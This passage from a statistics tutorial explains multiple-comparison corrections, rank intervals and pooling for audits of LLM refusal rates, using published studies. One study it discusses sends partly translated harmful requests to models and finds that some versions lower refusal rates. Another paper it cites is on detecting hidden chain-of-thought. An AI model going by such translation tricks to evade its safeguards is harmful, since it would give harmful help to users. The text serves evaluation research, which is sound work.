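| 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.30 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.70 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six languages differ significantly from English. One difference remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and five after Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold but counts as significant because the fifth-smallest is below its own threshold.

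Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests. Holm is never less powerful than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easy to do by hand. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. An auditor looking for languages that need closer study can usually tolerate one false lead in 20, but should be stricter when publicly naming a model as worse than its competitors.

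Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests depend on one another, but they can be needlessly strict when the tests are strongly correlated. For the ten identical models, Bonferroni requires a gap of 11.6 points, only slightly more than the 11.3 points required when the dependence is accounted for exactly. The difference is larger when tests nearly duplicate each other, as when an auditor tests the same responses under several similar definitions of refusal. The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, and comparisons of all pairs of models meet neither condition. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 4.4 for 45 tests.

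An auditor can also run fewer tests. Garg and colleagues gave each prompt five different introductions, which make ten pairs for each of 24 combinations of model and language. They first ran one test per combination, Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. This made a family of 24 tests for harmful prompts and another of 24 for harmless ones, instead of the 240 in each that testing every pair would have required.

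### The component-translation study

Zhou and colleagues show how much the choice of correction can matter. In October 2026 they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek two partly translated versions of each of 190 harmful requests. The two versions had different parts translated into the same language, either Spanish or Chinese. Before collecting the data, the researchers fixed a family of six tests. Four compared the refusal rates of the two versions, one for each combination of model and language. The other two tested whether each model's gap differed between Spanish and Chinese.

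| Comparison | Discordant pairs | Gap | Exact p-value | After Holm | After Holm, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Spanish | 12:2 | 5.3 points | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 13:3 | 5.3 points | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 12:2 | 5.3 points | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2:3 | −0.5 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Three gaps are significant on their own, but none is after Holm's correction, which produces adjusted p-values that can be compared directly with 0.05. DeepSeek's difference between languages had the smallest p-value in the family, so the correction multiplies the next smallest by five, which gives 0.0129 × 5 = 0.065. The two after that would become 0.0129 × 4 = 0.052 and 0.0213 × 3 = 0.064, but an adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it, so both rise to 0.065.

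DeepSeek's 5.8-point difference between languages was the only one of the six results that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.002). Gemini's difference was zero. But when the researchers compared the two models' differences directly, the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 12.4 points, so the data don't establish that the models differ in this respect.

Both Spanish gaps are significant after correction when a second judge labels the responses. The two judges agreed on about 98% of refusal labels, and each matched the human labels on at least 182 of 185 responses. DeepSeek's Spanish gap is 5.3 points under both judges. The second judge's p-value of 0.006 implies that the discordant pairs split 11 to 1 instead of 12 to 2, so losing one pair on each side moved the adjusted p-value from 0.065 to 0.025. The evidence is nearly the same under both judges, so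 there is no good reason to treat one result as a discovery and the other as a failure.

The researchers also corrected over all 46 tests they had run on refusals with the first judge. These included comparisons of other versions, average effects of translating each part, and interactions. After the main results were in, they added two models and corrected over 12 tests. Gemini's Spanish gap therefore has several p-values:

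| Correction | p-value for Gemini's Spanish gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.013 |
| Holm, six planned tests | 0.065 |
| Holm, 12 tests on four models | 0.12 |
| Holm, all 46 tests | 0.41 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, all 46 tests | 0.037 |

In the largest family, the Spanish gap is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because so many of the other results were strong. The published figures imply that 14 of the 46 tests had smaller p-values. These help little under Holm, which still corrects for the remaining 32 tests, but under Benjamini–Hochberg they give the Spanish gap a more lenient threshold. Gemini's Chinese gap narrowly misses significance, at 0.0515.

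One of the added models, Mistral Small 4, had a Spanish gap of 13.7 points, with discordant pairs split 28 to 2. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0000009, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 tests. The researchers still call this result exploratory because they chose the model after seeing the first results.

The study also measured how often the models gave harmful help, and corrected for multiple comparisons separately within each combination of outcome and judge. This made four families of tests, so the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 20%. In an earlier pilot, changing the judge affected the gaps between versions much less than the overall rates. Gemini's overall rate of harmful help rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, while the main contrast between versions went from 11.5 to 9.9 points. The corresponding contrast in refusal rates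 went from −11.0 to −8.8 points.

### Two broad audits

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether models refuse to write hateful text about some groups more readily than about others. They inserted 41 groups into 800 templates and sent each of the resulting 32,800 prompts once to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they ran under two filter settings. This made four setups, and for each one they ran chi-square tests on gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion, 16 tests in all.

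They used a significance threshold of 0.05 and report no correction for multiple comparisons, but a Bonferroni correction would not change which results are significant. It would lower the threshold to 0.003, and fifteen of the sixteen tests have p-values below 0.001. The remaining test, for gender in GPT-4o, is non-significant at either threshold, although its p-value is 0.209 in the table and 0.087 in the text.

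Many of the paper's conclusions concern particular groups, but a chi-square test can show only that refusal rates differ among the 21 nationalities, not which ones differ. The 41 groups make 275 pairs within the four attributes, or 1,100 over the four setups. For example, Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every setup. If three models ranked 21 nationalities at random, some nationality would be in the top three for all of them about 6% of the time. Americans, Canadians and the French were also consistently among the least refused, which makes a shared pattern more likely. The researchers then combined the most and least refused groups into identities such as Mexican men. They describe the combined groups' refusal rates as similar to those of the highly refused groups because the differences were not significant, but showing similarity would need an equivalence test.

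The second audit, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, is much larger, with over 700,000 responses from 15 models. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements, translated them into 13 languages and queried the online models from 12 countries. They separated outright refusals from "soft moderation", such as evasive answers, and used Holm's correction for most comparisons of languages, locations and models. After correction, 61 of the 78 language pairs differed significantly in outright refusals and 70 in soft moderation. Between 100 and 110 of the 120 model pairs differed, depending on the judge.

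Each language has about 54,000 responses, so at a refusal rate of 10%, even a trivial gap of 0.6 percentage points would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 78 language pairs if the responses were independent. They aren't, because they all come from the same 1,118 statements, and Holm's correction can't account for this dependence.

The paper also highlights the most divergent results, some with uncorrected p-values. On statements about German politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated just over 50% of responses when queried from India and about 29% from Brazil (p < 0.0001). This model was available in nine countries, which make 36 pairs, and there were 44 sets of statements, so the researchers could have highlighted any of 1,584 gaps. Each rate comes from about 250 responses to only 20 statements. If the responses were independent, the gap would be nearly five standard errors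 and would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap would be only 1.4 standard errors if, within each country, the model moderated a given statement either in every language or in none. Ten of the 20 statements were drawn at random, so the two countries may also have received partly different statements.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove systematic error. Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, and differed significantly from every other country except Cuba and Iran. But only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 were available in Russia. Claude had the highest moderation rate of all the models, and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest, was missing. In Cuba and Iran, only DeepSeek was available. Unless Lipphardt and colleagues adjusted for the mix of models, the differences between countries may reflect which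 models were available in each. They also queried each statement only once per setting because of the cost.

### How certain is a rank?

Significance tests between pairs of models can give confidence intervals for the models' ranks. If *a* models refuse significantly more than model X and *b* models refuse significantly less, the interval for X's rank among *K* models runs from 1 + *a* to *K* − *b*. Economists developed such intervals for rankings of countries and regions. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) found narrow intervals for the 50 most populous US commuting zones, ranked by social mobility, but a much less informative ranking when all the zones were included. Adding models to a leaderboard can also make its ranking less informative, because there are more comparisons and more models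 with similar refusal rates.

Chandrahas tested a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The table therefore supports these ranks:

| Model | Rank |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 1 to 2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3 |
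| GPT-4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B, Nemotron-4 340B | 5 to 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B | 8 to 9 |

Correcting over only the eight neighbouring pairs would be too lenient, because the data determined which models were neighbours. The tests were unpaired because results for each question weren't public. Paired tests might distinguish more of the models.

The other five gaps all have the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036. This appears to be the smallest value the simulation could produce. A test with 10,000 random reshufflings can't give a p-value below about 0.0001, and 0.0001 × 36 is 0.0036. In a family of more than 500 tests, that minimum would exceed Holm's first threshold, so no result could be significant. Large audits need more reshufflings or an exact test.

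With ten models, an interval for the rank of one model chosen in advance needs only the nine comparisons that involve it. Statements about the whole ranking, or about whichever model came first, need all 45. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe a software package, *csranks*, that handles both cases. It simulates the largest standardised error among the relevant differences, so it accounts for their dependence and can be less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It can also list every model that might belong in the top three. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a similar method and calls a pair of models "statistically unresolved" when the interval for their difference includes zero.

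Bootstrap rank intervals can be unreliable when models are tied, as they may be in a refusal audit where several models refuse practically everything. The bootstrap redraws the data many times, ranks the models each time and reports the range of ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found in simulations that these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals based on Holm's correction contained them 98% of the time even with ties.

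The intervals also depend on what the auditor treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects with 100 prompt wordings. The models had clearly distinct ranks when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth. By analogy, an auditor who wants a ranking to apply to new kinds of harm should treat the harm categories as the sample, and most audits have too few categories for narrow intervals.

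### Why the top result is usually exaggerated

In the example of ten identical models, the top model will have a measured refusal rate of about 89% on average, although its true rate is 85%. If the auditor tests it again on fresh prompts, the measured rate will probably fall by about 4 points. A reader might conclude that the developer had loosened the model's safeguards.

Reporting only significant gaps exaggerates them in the same way. Suppose the true difference between two models is 3 points and each model answers its own 200 prompts. The unpaired test finds a significant difference only if the measured gap is at least 7 points, which happens about 13% of the time. These significant gaps average almost 9 points, about three times the true value, and about one in 50 has the wrong sign. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse, because a gap must then be even larger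 to be significant.

The auditor can avoid the exaggeration by using half of the prompts to find the most extreme models or languages and the other half to estimate their rates. These estimates are less precise, but the selection hasn't biased them.

### Choices made after seeing the data

An auditor may run only one test and still have had many chances to find a difference. One comparison has 32 possible analyses if the auditor can choose among four definitions of refusal, between two judges, between keeping and dropping unclear responses, and between percentage points and odds. If the auditor looks at the data first and then picks an analysis that seems sensible, the published p-value doesn't account for the other 31. No later correction can fix this, because nobody knows which analyses the auditor would have chosen if the data had been different.

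The pilot by Zhou and colleagues shows that such findings can be fragile. They asked each of two versions twice and counted it as harmful if either response was. In one group of 53 requests, the versions differed by 13.2 points in harmful help (p = 0.039), while in another group of 38 there was no gap. When they counted only the first response, the gaps were 5.7 and 7.9 points, so the second group had the larger one. When they counted only the second, the gaps were 11.3 points and zero. They used the pilot to design the main study and didn't present the difference between the groups as a finding.

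The remedy is to write down the main comparison, the definition of refusal, the family of tests and the exclusion rules before collecting the data. A public registry provides better evidence that this was done in advance than a private file. The researchers had recorded their six tests in the experiment's settings, which they describe as an internal specification.

A measure chosen in advance can still be a poor one. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often models invent names of software packages, preregistered the share of all responses that contain an invented name. Refusals contain no invented names, so they lower this rate, and one model refused 31.5% of requests while another refused 1.3%. The paper reports both the preregistered rate and the share of package names that were invented, which excludes refusals. Adding an analysis is harmless if the report says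 which one was planned.

### The case against routine correction

The main drawback of correction is lost power. To detect a given gap with 80% power after Bonferroni correction over 45 pairs, an auditor needs about 2.1 times as many prompts as for a single test. For 945 comparisons the factor is 3.0, so the number of prompts needed rises slowly once there are many comparisons. But few auditors can double or triple their prompts, and missing a real difference can also do harm. If a model's safeguards fail in one language and the auditor reports the gap as non-significant, people who use the model in that language may be left exposed.

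How many significant results a correction removes depends on how large the effects are. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) made 48 comparisons covering 12 combinations of model and task. Ten combinations had at least one significant result before Holm's correction, and nine did afterwards. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of 16 results were significant without correction and six with it. The result that lost significance was a negative control, where the researchers had expected no effect. In another of that paper's analyses, with 63 tests, Holm's correction reduced the share of significant results from 84–91% to 65–84%, while the Benjamini–Hochberg correction left it unchanged.

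A deeper objection is that the choice of family, the set of tests corrected together, is arbitrary. The evidence for Gemini's Spanish gap was 12 prompts against two regardless of what else the researchers tested, but its Holm-adjusted p-value ranged from 0.065 to 0.41 depending on the family. An auditor could avoid correction by publishing each comparison in a separate paper. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* groups its tests by the claim they support, which is a reasonable rule. If the claim is that a model refuses less in at least one of eight languages, all eight tests belong together, because any of them could make the claim look true. If an operator in Kenya asked about Swahili before the audit began, the Swahili test can be reported without correcting for the other seven.

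Partial pooling avoids the choice of a family. It estimates how much the models really differ and pulls each measured rate towards the average:

pooled rate = average + B × (measured rate − average), with B = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and s is the standard error of each measured rate. A mixed model does the same on the log-odds scale. Suppose ten models have an average refusal rate of 85% and their measured rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. If each model was tested on 200 prompts, sampling error accounts for 6.4 of the 16 squared points of variance, which leaves 9.6 for real differences, so B is 0.6. A model with a measured rate of 93% gets a pooled estimate of 89.8%.

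The pooled estimates also have smaller standard errors. In this example, the 95% interval for the difference between two models excludes zero once the measured gap reaches about 9 points, compared with 7.0 points for a single test and 11.6 for Bonferroni. Pooling would pull all the rates to about 85% if the models had differed no more than chance predicts (B near zero), and would hardly move them if the models had differed widely (B near 1).

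Pooling assumes that the models are similar enough for their average to help estimate each model's rate. If one model really refuses nearly everything, pooling will pull its estimated rate towards the rates of models that don't, which could hide the result the auditor was looking for. With only ten models, the estimate of τ is also rough, so the auditor should publish the unpooled rates as well.
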